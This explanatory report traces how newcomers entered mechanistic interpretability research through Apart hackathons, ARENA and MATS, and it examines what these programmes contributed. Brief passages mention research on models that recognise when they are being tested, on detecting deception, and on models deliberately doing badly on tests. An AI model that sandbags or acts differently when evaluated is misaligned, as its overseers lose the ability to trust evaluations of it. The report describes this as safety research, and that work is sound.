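Two of the four winning teams didn't need TransformerLens. The Connect Four team wasn't studying a language model, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and Persson's team adapted MEMIT's code for their paper. Although Nanda gave the opening talk and helped to judge, teams could win without using his tools. The library probably mattered most to people who wanted to study attention heads or neurons in a small language model and had only a weekend.

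### Entries that didn't win

Two entries on tiny transformers are probably closer to what a typical beginner achieved. In *Algorithmic bit-wise boolean task on a transformer*, Mitelut, Scheurer and colleagues trained models to carry out simple logical operations and described patterns in the attention and MLP layers. Another participant suggested ablating heads and neurons to test their explanations, which so far rested only on correlations. One commenter congratulated the team on what they had managed with "6 hours and 0 experience". The entry came seventh for interpretability and 24th for reproducibility.

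ojorgensen, Miller and colleagues, in *How to find the minimum of a list*, argued that their model picks out small numbers by attending to them most strongly. A reviewer asked how this would make the model output the numbers in the right order, and whether the MLP layer was doing that part. The entry came 11th for interpretability and 22nd for relevance to safety.

Two members of this team, Joseph Miller and StefanHex (the forum name of Stefan Heimersheim), returned for Apart's next interpretability hackathon in January 2023. It took place in 11 locations and drew 15 entries, and Miller and Clement Neo won. StefanHex's entry, *Trafo Mech Int on the web!*, is a website that runs standard experiments without any coding. It came first for reproducibility.

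Nanda's feedback in January was again more useful than the rankings. Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer used an automatic tool to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small that predicts "he" or "she" from a name. The circuit reached 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of the possible pairs of component and token position. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, because most positions in the sentence probably don't matter for the task.

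In *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, Lo used GPT-3 to describe what neurons respond to. Nanda checked one neuron and found that it fired on the "1" in "Page: 1" in one document format, which was much more specific than GPT-3's description. Another judge pointed Lo to Foote's November entry.

### One neuron for "an"

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so to choose correctly it needs some information about the next word before writing it. Miller and Neo investigated how it does this in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, published in February 2023 as an extended version of their winning entry.

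They struggled to find a prompt for which GPT-2 Small favoured "an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large. Given a prompt about picking something from an apple tree, the larger model gave "an" a probability of 64%, and changing "apple" to "lemon" made it favour "a". To find where the choice happens, they used a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the model's final matrix, as though the model ended there. The score for "an" jumped relative to the score for "a" after the MLP in layer 31.

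Miller and Neo then copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run. Copying the output of that whole MLP restored 49% of the original logit difference, while copying just one of its 5,120 neurons, number 892, restored 50%, so the rest of the layer added nothing to the recovery on this prompt. Nanda was surprised that patching single neurons had worked. He found this result convincing but most of the other evidence weaker. The team had also negated the neuron's activation to disable it, and he said that setting it to zero or to an average would have been more principled.

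He suggested examining the neuron's direct effect on the logits and its activation on other text, and the extended version does both. If the neuron's activation is *a*, its output weights are *w*, and *e* is the list of numbers that represents a token, the neuron adds roughly

*a* × (*w* · *e*)

to that token's logit, leaving aside later layers and a final rescaling. For neuron 892, *w* · *e* was higher for "an" than for any other token, and no other neuron in the model had a higher value for "an". In about ten million tokens of varied text, "an" was the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always the top prediction at the highest activations. The model made "an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the word appeared 12,000 times, which explains why a suitable prompt was so hard to find.

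Miller and Neo also used the weights to look for other neurons that predict a particular token. Their first candidate predicted "though", but also "however". They then searched for pairs of a neuron and a token in which the neuron strongly favoured that token and no other neuron favoured it as much. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation closely tracked how often the model predicted the token.

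A reader asked whether the result might come from trying many similar tasks and reporting the one that worked. Miller and Neo answered that it was the first task they had investigated. They had found the neuron that writes "an", and signs that attention in layer 26 brings in information about the apple. But they hadn't fully answered their original question, because they didn't know how the model gets from that information to the neuron.

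### Fifty lines of code

StefanHex also wrote a tutorial, *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, while he was at MATS in the winter of 2022. In it, he promises to teach practical research in a weekend, with 50 lines of code or less. Nanda linked to a draft in his guide for the January hackathon.

StefanHex starts with "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which GPT-2 Small continues with "Hart". He writes altered prompts that change the surname, the first "Alex" or the second one. Then he copies the residual stream from an altered run into the original run, one layer and position at a time. When the surname is changed to Carroll, patching the surname's position in the early layers switches the prediction to "Carroll". Around layer 10, the information moves to the final position, and after that only patching the final position has much effect. Changing the first "Alex" leaves the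 model with no way to predict the right surname, but doesn't favour any other.

GPT-2 Small spreads this work over many layers, so StefanHex repeats the experiment on a two-layer model and patches its heads one at a time. L0H2 writes information about the first name at the surname's position, and L1H6 copies the surname to the end. He looks at attention patterns only afterwards, to check his guesses. He finds the same kind of induction circuit that learners find in ARENA's exercise, but he starts from an ordinary sentence and asks what information the model needs to complete it. That is closer to how a researcher would approach a new behaviour. He also says he couldn't tell what one of the important heads was doing.

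At a later Apart hackathon, Mikhail L, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how models continue familiar sequences, a problem from Nanda's list, in *One is 1*. They adapted Nanda's exploratory notebook, Miller and Neo's code for patching neurons, and code by McDougall. In GPT-2 Small, the attention head L9H1 had the largest effect for digits, number words, months and days of the week, which suggests that the model uses some of the same components for all four. They reported problems with their final test of the circuit and left their mistakes in so that other beginners could learn from them.

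### After the weekend

Apart also has a research fellowship, Apart Lab, for aspiring AI safety researchers. The papers on neurons and model editing give the best idea of what support after a hackathon can add. Both list Apart as the lead authors' affiliation and have Kran and two academics, Fazl Barez and Ioannis Konstas, as co-authors. Foote's weekend report had two case studies, whereas the paper tested 300 neurons. Hoelscher-Obermaier's team went from a few striking examples to a benchmark of 21,919 edits, which they used on three models. The original ideas all came from the weekend, but the repetition and controls made the findings much more credible. It isn't clear how much of that improvement was due to the fellowship and how much to co-authors and persistence.

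Apart's hackathons soon covered other subjects. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page collects posts from the events. It includes results from a hackathon on testing AI systems in early January 2023 and solutions to interpretability challenges set by the researcher Stephen Casper. The posts from 2024 cover risks to democracy, deception in language models, and computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of how systems store and process information. Apart Research now says its hackathons are for AI security and governance.

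Apart has continued to hold occasional hackathons on interpretability. One, held with the company Martian, was about interpreting routers, which are programs that choose which language model should answer a request. Fifteen people attended the Toronto site, which Trajectory Labs hosted. In *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*, Trajectory Labs advised people to register at least a week early and join Apart's brainstorming sessions, so that they could arrive on Saturday with an idea and a team.

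## How did MATS select and train interpretability researchers?

Unlike a weekend hackathon, MATS offered newcomers an experienced researcher's help with one project over several months. It groups its participants, called scholars or fellows, into streams. Each stream has one or more mentors, who share a research agenda and supervise the scholars they choose. Scholars work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley with some in London, and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They can then apply to stay for another six to twelve months.

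In winter 2022–23, MATS supported 58 scholars and 17 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing and meals, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

### Interpretability's share of MATS

MATS selects its mentors first, because it thinks they are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. For winter 2023–24, when money was short, MATS divided the places among the mentors, who chose their own scholars. It accepted 63 of 429 applicants, and mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

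MATS has some influence over what the field studies because it chooses mentors. It was training about 60 people at a time in a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally shift the field toward that style. Interpretability featured in 52% of that winter's final presentations, and MATS planned to reduce its dominance in later rounds. MATS's *Summer 2023* puts mechanistic interpretability at about a fifth of projects in the previous round. The rise may be smaller than these figures suggest, since the 52% could include other kinds of interpretability.

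MATS now has seven tracks, including biosecurity and policy. None is specifically for interpretability, but several streams work on it. The Alignment Research Center's stream looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's, has a stream that compares interpretability techniques with simpler ones on safety problems.

### Nanda's early cohorts

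Nanda was already mentoring in winter 2022–23, when, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, Gurnee worked with him on extracting concepts from superposition. In summer 2023, 19 people finished Nanda's training phase and nine went on to do research with him. That August he told The Inside View that he supervised them in the evenings, alongside his job at Google DeepMind, and spent about two hours a week on each project. His scholars had spent much of their first month going through his getting-started guide.

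The next training phase had more structure. Nanda accepted 30 people to train remotely in late 2023. For three weeks he did research live in front of them, lectured on the main techniques and on sparse autoencoders, and held sessions to brainstorm open problems. The trainees programmed in pairs, debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful, and read four papers in groups, including the one that ARENA's exercises on indirect object identification are based on. They then did a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda used the results to choose ten people for the research phase in Berkeley, where they continued their sprint projects in the same pairs.

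Twenty-four trainees received a stipend, and 15 more took part without one because there wasn't enough money. That makes 39 people rather than 30, probably because some were auditing the training with no chance of going further.

### Twelve hours on an unsolved problem

When Nanda opened applications in August 2025, he set out the process in detail:

1. **Research task.** The applicant spends about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and writes up what they learned. They can take up to two more hours for a summary. General study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit.
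2. **Online phase.** About 32 people take part in a paid five-week programme. For the first three weeks they study part time, try small projects and look for a partner. For the last two they work full time on a sprint in pairs.
3. **Research phase.** The eight or so people with the best sprint projects spend 12 weeks in Berkeley. They work in pairs on a paper, and each pair has a 90-minute meeting with Nanda every week.
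4. **Extension.** Many stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and some write a second.

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same format for the following round. Applications closed on 23 December 2025, the online phase ran in February and March, and the research phase ran from June to August. The odds of advancing from training to research have fallen from nine in 19 in summer 2023 to about one in four.

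Unlike ARENA's learners, applicants have to choose the question, the prompts and the measure of success themselves. Nanda's ideal applicant teaches him something new by proposing a hypothesis, looking for evidence both for and against it, and explaining the results clearly. Reproducing the name circuit flawlessly would show that an applicant can code, but not whether they can tell an interesting question from a dull one or notice that their own explanation is wrong.

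Nanda wants to see how applicants would work in practice, so he encourages them to use language models. He provides a file of about 600,000 tokens, containing papers, source code and ARENA tutorials, for them to give to the model. But he rejects write-ups that read like careless model output. MATS bans language models in its general application, except in tests that explicitly allow them. That application includes short written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who advance on the empirical track may also have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours before mentors review them.

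Nanda designed the research task so that he could judge people by their work instead of their credentials, though he admits his judgements are still very noisy. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to use MATS's own data, suggests that he picks different people than the central process does. Of 23 of his trainees who also went through central screening for summer 2026, 14 scored too low to pass. At least one stream later ranked eight of those 14 among the applicants it wanted. However, that stream may have been Nanda's own, in which case the ranking doesn't show whether other mentors agreed with him.

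Nanda warns that many people find the competition in the online phase stressful, and that participants have to organise most of their own learning. In the summer 2025 round, five of the people he turned down found other MATS mentors through the online phase, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Conmy also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

### What a supervisor adds

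Nanda distinguishes the daily work of coding and running experiments from what he calls research taste. Taste includes choosing a good problem, designing an experiment that can settle a question, and knowing when to give up. He thinks taste takes a long time to learn because the feedback is poor. A mistake in a hook may show up within minutes, but someone who abandons a project might never find out whether it would have worked.

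Using research taste takes very little time, though, so a mentor can apply theirs to scholars' projects in a weekly meeting. For example, reminding a pair to compare their steering vector with a random one takes a few seconds and could save them a month of work on a false result.

Nanda also points scholars to papers they have missed and manages them with a light touch. Scholars have told him he is good at finding flaws in their work and coming up with ideas, but that he expects them to work independently and can be blunt.

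MATS surveyed scholars across the whole programme. In summer 2023, 61% attributed at least half of MATS's value to their mentor, which supports the idea that mentors matter. The following winter's scholars rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale, reporting average gains of 1.9 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste. The smaller gain in taste fits Nanda's view that taste is slow to learn, although people may also find it harder to judge their own taste than their knowledge.

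### Explaining one attention head

Three papers by Nanda's scholars show how far their work went beyond the exercises. *Copy Suppression* began with an unanswered question about the name circuit. In July 2023 Conmy, who had co-written the paper on that circuit, received $52,000 to work with Nanda. According to ARM Fund's grant record, *Arthur Conmy*, he was investigating why the circuit contains heads that make the right answer less likely. He wrote the paper with McDougall, Rushing and others.

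ARENA introduces L10H7 to learners as an attention head that makes GPT-2 Small worse at one kind of sentence. Conmy, McDougall and Rushing wanted to know what it does across text like the model's training data. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The team checked this explanation against the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were about to predict a given token. For 96% of tokens, it would attend most to that same token.

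A head that only matched similar tokens might also pass the second test, because GPT-2 uses the same list of numbers to represent a token at the input and to score it at the output. So the team ran a control in which the query represented a token the model had read, not one it was predicting. In that control, the head matched tokens much less reliably, so it seems to respond to predictions.

Finally, they removed everything the head did except copy suppression. They measured how much this changed the model's output probabilities, using the same formula that Hoelscher-Obermaier's team used for the side effects of editing. They compared the result with the change from replacing the head's whole direct effect with an average:

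share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains / change when the whole effect is gone)

If the two changes were 0.023 and 0.100, for example, the share explained would be 77%. The actual result was 76.9%. The test was fairly lenient about where the head attends, since it kept the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. A stricter version gave a lower share. The team also couldn't say exactly when the head suppresses a token, or how strongly.

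### Following a circuit through an MLP layer

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) tried to make MLP layers easier to include in circuits. They trained transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLP layers that Apollo's project list also recommended, on GPT-2 Small and two larger models.

Suppose that a transcoder feature in an early layer has activation *z* and writes to the residual stream in direction *d*. A feature in a later layer reads from the stream in direction *e*. Leaving aside rescaling, the first feature's direct contribution to the second is

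*z* × (*d* · *e*)

Only *z* depends on the text. If *d* · *e* is 0.5, the contribution is 2 on a text where *z* is 4, and zero on a text where the first feature is inactive. A researcher can therefore calculate the connections between features once, then look up which of them matter for a particular text. This isn't possible with sparse autoencoders across an MLP layer, because one feature's effect on another passes through the layer's neurons and changes with the input.

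To test the method, the researchers tried to work out what some features respond to without reading the texts that activated them. They used one feature's connections to correctly identify that it responds to semicolons between academic citations. They also applied the method to a published circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a range of years with a later year.

A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, so a circuit found this way may leave out some of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why a head attends where it does, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Nanda points out that the paper appeared nine months before Anthropic's better-known work with transcoders. The attribution graphs that ARENA began teaching in 2026 build on the same idea.

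### How a model recognises a name

Chat models sometimes make up facts about people or films they know nothing about, and sometimes say that they don't know. To study this problem, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about athletes, films, songs and cities. They separated the names for which the models could recall several facts from those the models got entirely wrong.

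They then used sparse autoencoders that others had already trained to find features that distinguished the two groups. For each feature and type of name, they calculated

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find features that weren't specific to one type, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across all four types. For example, a feature that scored 0.6 on all four would rank above one that scored 0.9 on athletes but 0.1 on the rest, because the athlete feature probably has more to do with sport than with whether the model recognizes a name.

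When the researchers steered the chat model with these features, the direction for unknown names made it decline questions about names it knew, and the direction for known names made it more willing to invent facts about obscure ones. They compared these effects with those of randomly chosen features. Adding the direction for unknown names also reduced the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. The autoencoders came from the model before chat training, so that training seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned.

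It's less clear what distinction the features track. Names the model can recall facts about are usually also common in its training text, so the features may track familiarity instead of recall. The steering experiments don't separate these possibilities. In an exercise, the author would already have decided what counts as knowing a name.

### Fifty people and thirty papers

By his own count, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS by August 2025. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences, and many of the 30 were too recent to have finished peer review. His scholars have studied how chat models come to refuse requests, among other subjects. The current MATS page for his stream, *Neel Nanda*, gives the number of scholars as about 60 in one place and about 50 in another.

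That is a lot of research for one mentor working mostly in short weekly meetings. The amount doesn't show how much Nanda's supervision contributed, because he chose people who had already done well in a two-week sprint. Comparing them with people who narrowly missed out would help only partly, since he helps some of those people with papers too.

### From reverse-engineering to studying behaviour

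An older MATS page, *AI Interpretability*, describes Nanda's focus as reverse-engineering the algorithms that neural networks learn. Since mid-2024, he has become more pessimistic about understanding models completely in this way.

His problem list for applicants in February 2025, *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, shows the change. Nanda wrote that in previous rounds he had mainly wanted projects on sparse autoencoders. He would still supervise them, but he preferred work that measured or fixed the method's basic problems. He was now more interested in models that reason at length before answering. He also suggested model diffing, or comparing a model before and after further training to find what changed.

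Other projects on the list concern behaviour that matters for safety. Earlier researchers had found that chat models infer a user's age, gender and education from very little information. Nanda wondered whether models also track a user's mood during a conversation, and whether they ever try to change it. He warned that the most interesting behaviour often appears in the largest models, which are difficult for a beginner to run. But he thought reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters were worth studying.

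He also wanted people to choose a task that makes sense without reference to interpretability, and to test whether looking inside the model beats other methods. If it does, the researcher has probably learned something real. Linear probes and steering vectors are fine, and the method doesn't have to involve circuits.

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out a similar approach for its own work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for a larger safety goal. It starts with the simplest method, such as changing the prompt, and develops something more complex only if that fails. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of models that realise they are being tested. Anthropic had studied this in a Claude Sonnet model and found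 that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

For winter 2027, Nanda's stream page suggests studying how to detect deception, working out why a model did something worrying, or stopping models from recognising tests. Applicants can read a model's written reasoning and make careful changes to it, without having to look at activations.

For example, the February 2025 list includes the question of whether a reasoning model makes steady progress on a hard maths problem or keeps trying things until it gets lucky. To test this, an applicant could take 30 lines of reasoning that led to a correct answer, cut them off at several points, and have the model finish 20 times from each cut. Suppose it succeeds 20% of the time from the beginning, 25% after line 10 and 90% after line 20. The key idea probably appears between lines 10 and 20, and more cuts would narrow it down. Success rates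 of 20%, 45% and 70% would look more like steady progress. The applicant should repeat this on other problems and on failed attempts, because the success rate in a successful attempt has to reach 100% by the end, however the model got there.

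## Who entered the field by these routes?

Most people who came through ARENA and MATS already had technical training, and many had decided to work on AI safety. Nanda chooses his scholars by their work on a research task, but many also had strong credentials. In August 2025, he listed the backgrounds of 33 people from his four most recent cohorts. Nine were current or recent doctoral students in machine learning, three were master's students in the subject and one was a postdoc in it, so 13 (39%) had studied machine learning at graduate level. There were also seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, three independent researchers, two quantitative traders, a physics doctoral student, a neuroscience postdoc and a former entrepreneur.

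Fewer had worked on interpretability. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had done very little of it before.

### ARENA's intake

The table compares ARENA's last five classes.

| Run | Participants | Held or pursuing a doctorate | Over a year as a software engineer | Women | AI safety posts confirmed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | at least 10 | not given | 4 |
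| Spring 2025 | 28 | 11 | 5 | not given | 8 |
| Autumn 2025 | 27 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| January 2026 | 29 | 7 | 7 | 10 | none reported |
| Summer 2026 | 26 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

For autumn 2024, ARENA counted only engineers with more than four years' experience, so the true figure for that class may be higher.

In its report on the summer 2026 class, ARENA said the class had many academics, whereas earlier classes were weighted towards mid-career software engineers. That description of earlier classes fits autumn 2024, but in spring 2025 doctoral students and graduates already outnumbered experienced engineers by more than two to one. The two groups were about equal in the next two classes. The classes are so small that a difference of four or five people can look like a trend. ARENA said the 2025 shift towards academics wasn't deliberate, and suggested that it came from favouring applicants who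 had already engaged seriously with AI safety.

Not everyone with a doctorate had experience in machine learning. The 2026 class included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, many of them hoping to leave academia. Only one participant was working as a software engineer when the course began. Eight were in AI safety jobs or fellowships, counting independent researchers and people who had just finished another programme.

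The programmes share some graduates. ARENA lists MATS among its alumni's destinations, and at least one former MATS scholar later studied at ARENA. Adding up the programmes' totals therefore counts some people twice.

Ages varied most in autumn 2025, when ARENA reported participants ranging from an 18-year-old student to a 53-year-old who had worked in software, consulting and academia. Women made up between 22% and 34% of participants in the three classes for which ARENA gives a figure.

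### Where they went next

O'Rourke and McDougall reported that by the end of the 2023 course, an evaluations team at OpenAI had hired one participant and another was in the final round of interviews at Google DeepMind. Many of the others were undergraduates who wouldn't be looking for a job for another year or two.

In the five later classes, 22 of 143 participants had a confirmed post in AI safety by the end. Few of these posts can be credited to the course, because all six people with posts in summer 2026 had them before it started, as did most of the eight in spring 2025. These people came to ARENA partly to prepare for work they had already found.

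Another six of the 2026 participants were in hiring processes, two of which had come about because the participants were at ARENA. ARENA calls these two cases "counterfactual placements", but neither person had been hired yet. In January 2026, ARENA reported one such case. Participants fill in these surveys on the last day of a five-week course, which is too early to pick up most career changes.

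In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four rounds, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which together make up the 78% that MATS reports. One person was working on making AI more capable.

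Of the respondents, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. They came from every part of MATS, though MATS noted that many of those who planned to stay in research were interested in interpretability.

The 54% who didn't reply could change the result a great deal. If *q* is the share of them working on alignment, the share among all alumni is

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *q* ≈ 0.36 + 0.54*q*

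The share in the field would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were in it, 63% if half were, and 90% if all were. The true figure was probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. But some busy researchers will have ignored the survey too.

In 2026, MATS put the share at 80% of more than 527 alumni. After the survey, it had begun looking up where each former scholar worked, mostly from public information. If the newer figure comes from that search, non-response is less of a problem. Neither figure shows what these people would have done without MATS.

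### Joseph Bloom's career

Joseph Bloom was already one of TransformerLens's two maintainers when he joined Nanda's MATS stream in winter 2023–24. He had studied computational biology and statistics in Melbourne, then worked for two years as a data scientist at a company that studied proteins. He had also led career development at ARENA, where he spoke one-to-one with most of the 2023 participants about their projects and independent research.

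Bloom received $51,400 through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, to study small models trained to act in a grid world. He worked with Jay Bailey, the former software engineer who made the spreadsheet of Nanda's problems. They found and altered some of a model's internal representations, but several of their attempts to find circuits failed. Google DeepMind had also interviewed Bloom and turned him down.

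When sparse autoencoders began to look promising, Bloom asked his two main funders and Nanda whether he should switch to working on them, and all three said yes. At MATS he trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and released a set of them with his code. He estimated that training one took 12 hours at $3 an hour, so a set of 12 cost about $400, not counting repeat runs with different settings.

Bloom later wrote SAE Lens, a library for working with sparse autoencoders, and co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. He then joined the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where he is head of model transparency, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. His earlier team there worked on white box control, which means monitoring or changing a model's activations to prevent harm. AISI describes this as an application of mechanistic interpretability. The team began by trying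 to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests.

Free software clearly mattered to Bloom, who helped maintain it and built on it, but so did a quantitative degree, more than $50,000 from donors and the contacts he made at ARENA. He turned down MATS's funding because he had his own grants, so its stipend can't explain what he did next. Nanda's supervision may have made a difference, but Bloom had already changed topic and started writing his own training code. He was already doing research, and MATS seems to have helped him do it better.

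### Would they have come anyway?

ARENA chooses participants mainly for their technical skill and for how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. It also advertises in fairly narrow channels, such as AI safety Slack groups and the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, so most applicants already know something about the subject. If ARENA is good at spotting people who will go into AI safety, many of its graduates will do so even if the course has no effect on them.

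Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 500 applicants will enter the field whether or not they take a course. The course admits 30 people, including 20 of those 100. Even if the course changes nothing, 67% of its graduates will enter the field, compared with 17% of the people it rejected (80 out of 470). Someone who sees only those percentages could easily conclude that the course had quadrupled people's chances.

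ARENA's participants were already fairly committed when they arrived. In each of the last five runs, their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them was between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10 beforehand, and between 8.2 and 8.7 by the end. The largest rise, 1.3 points, was in summer 2026, when many participants were academics from other subjects. Some people become less sure, as two did in 2024, and it is also useful for them to learn that within five weeks.

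MATS asked its alumni more directly about its influence, and 78% of those who replied said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though "possibly" can mean anything from a slim chance to a good one. One person wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all without MATS, and was unsure whether that was a good thing.

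The founding of Apollo Research is a more convincing case. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let them see one another's work before committing. Apollo later published the project list that partly replaced Nanda's. But Hobbhahn already had a background in machine learning research, so MATS brought together people who could already do the work, and software had little to do with it.

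### Separating the tools from everything else

A MATS fellow gets a mentor, colleagues, an office, housing, a computing budget and a stipend. TransformerLens and ARENA's notebooks are free to everyone, so access to them doesn't distinguish fellows from the applicants MATS rejected.

In the MATS survey, 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. 30% of respondents would have taken part without any money, so some payment may have been necessary for up to 70%. People who couldn't afford to take three months off even with the stipend probably never applied, so they wouldn't have been included in the survey.

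ARENA's participants valued skills more than MATS scholars did. When asked in summer 2026 for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine learning skills or knowledge, and 12 mentioned personal connections. The difference isn't surprising, because ARENA teaches through exercises all day, while MATS scholars spend most of their time on research.

Attending a programme can also help someone get a job, whatever they learned there. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for Bloom's team at AISI, lists training "such as through the MATS program" as a useful signal in research scientist applicants, separately from interpretability experience. A good researcher who learned from the free notebooks can offer the experience but not the training. Among the MATS alumni who replied to the survey, 49% said MATS had helped their job applications by improving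 their skills, and 38% said it had given them achievements that employers could easily recognise.

Timing makes the library's effect even harder to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, within a few weeks of Apart's first interpretability hackathon, ARENA's first course and Nanda's list. Many more people became interested in language models, and some of them would have looked for a way to study one. If the number of newcomers to interpretability rose sharply in 2023, either the library or ChatGPT's release could explain it.

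Applications to ARENA doubled between the autumn 2025 and summer 2026 courses. TransformerLens had been available for more than three years by then, so it can't be the main reason for this later interest.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

The effect of a course would be easier to measure by comparing the later careers of applicants who only just got in with those of applicants who only just missed out. The two groups should have similar skills and commitment, so any difference would be mostly due to the offer of a place. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

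A single class would be too small. If ARENA tracked 20 people on each side of the line, and two years later 12 of the first group and eight of the second worked in AI safety, the gap would be 20 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, would run from −10 to +50 points. If ARENA pooled five classes, with 100 people on each side and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 34 points, and a real effect would be much more likely.

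Some people turn down their places, often for reasons that also affect their careers. ARENA should therefore keep them in the group that received offers, and adjust afterwards. If 80% of that group attended, and nobody in the other group did, the effect on those who attended would be

20 / 0.8 = 25 percentage points

Rejected applicants might also go to MATS or TARA, or get into ARENA on their next attempt. Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff would then measure what ARENA adds beyond the alternatives people find for themselves, which is probably what its funders most want to know. A lottery among borderline applicants would give a cleaner comparison, because ARENA wouldn't have to assume that the two groups were alike.

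Neither method would measure the effect of TransformerLens, because people in both groups can download it. A researcher could instead compare the growth of interpretability with that of another area of AI safety that had the same funders and the same boom in interest, but no comparable library or course. O'Rourke and McDougall attributed interpretability's popularity partly to teaching material, but the field may also have attracted people because it was fashionable or fun, or because Anthropic kept publishing striking results.

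There is good evidence that these routes brought in people who had no job at an AI lab. There is much weaker evidence on whether those people would otherwise have done something else. They probably reached research sooner and with better contacts than they would have alone, and some chose interpretability over another part of AI safety. A smaller number may have changed careers only because of a programme.

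### People who couldn't take part

Five of the 33 people ARENA selected for spring 2025 couldn't attend, and several people selected for summer 2026 also couldn't. ARENA aims for classes of 30, and attributed the smaller 2025 class to problems with visas and availability.

ARENA covers travel and accommodation but, at least in 2024, paid no stipend, so participants had to go up to five weeks without pay or use their holiday. It announced the 2024 course only two months ahead. Several participants said this made it hard to arrange time off, and ARENA thought it had probably lost good applicants because of it. Since then, it has told people they have a place about six weeks before the course starts.

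Online programmes have their own barriers. Nanda held most sessions of his 2025 training phase between 5 and 8 p.m. British time, which is after midnight in Tokyo. He made them optional, but people who skipped them missed a chance to meet possible research partners. The spread of TARA's Saturday classes suggests that many people couldn't leave their jobs for a full-time course.

None of the programmes can count the people who never heard of them. ARENA advertises narrowly to avoid sorting through thousands of unsuitable applications, so a good programmer with no connection to AI safety is unlikely to come across the course.

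### The researchers who were already there

Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, did not enter by these routes because they were already in the field. They had been looking inside language models since at least 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018. By 2020, their main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), had added a separate interpretability track to its conference.

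Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a second community formed alongside this one. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. His approach was new in computer vision, but when his group moved to language models in 2021, its methods and aims were close to those NLP researchers already had.

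The newcomers who followed often came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and many worried that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, for fear of helping to make AI more capable. Many academics didn't know this work existed.

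Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. Nanda's figures only partly support this, since 13 of his 33 scholars had studied machine learning at graduate level. Saphra and Wiegreffe also sort papers into communities by how the lead authors entered the field, because the methods overlap too much to distinguish the communities reliably. By that definition, an ARENA graduate and an NLP doctoral student could run the same experiment and be placed in different communities.

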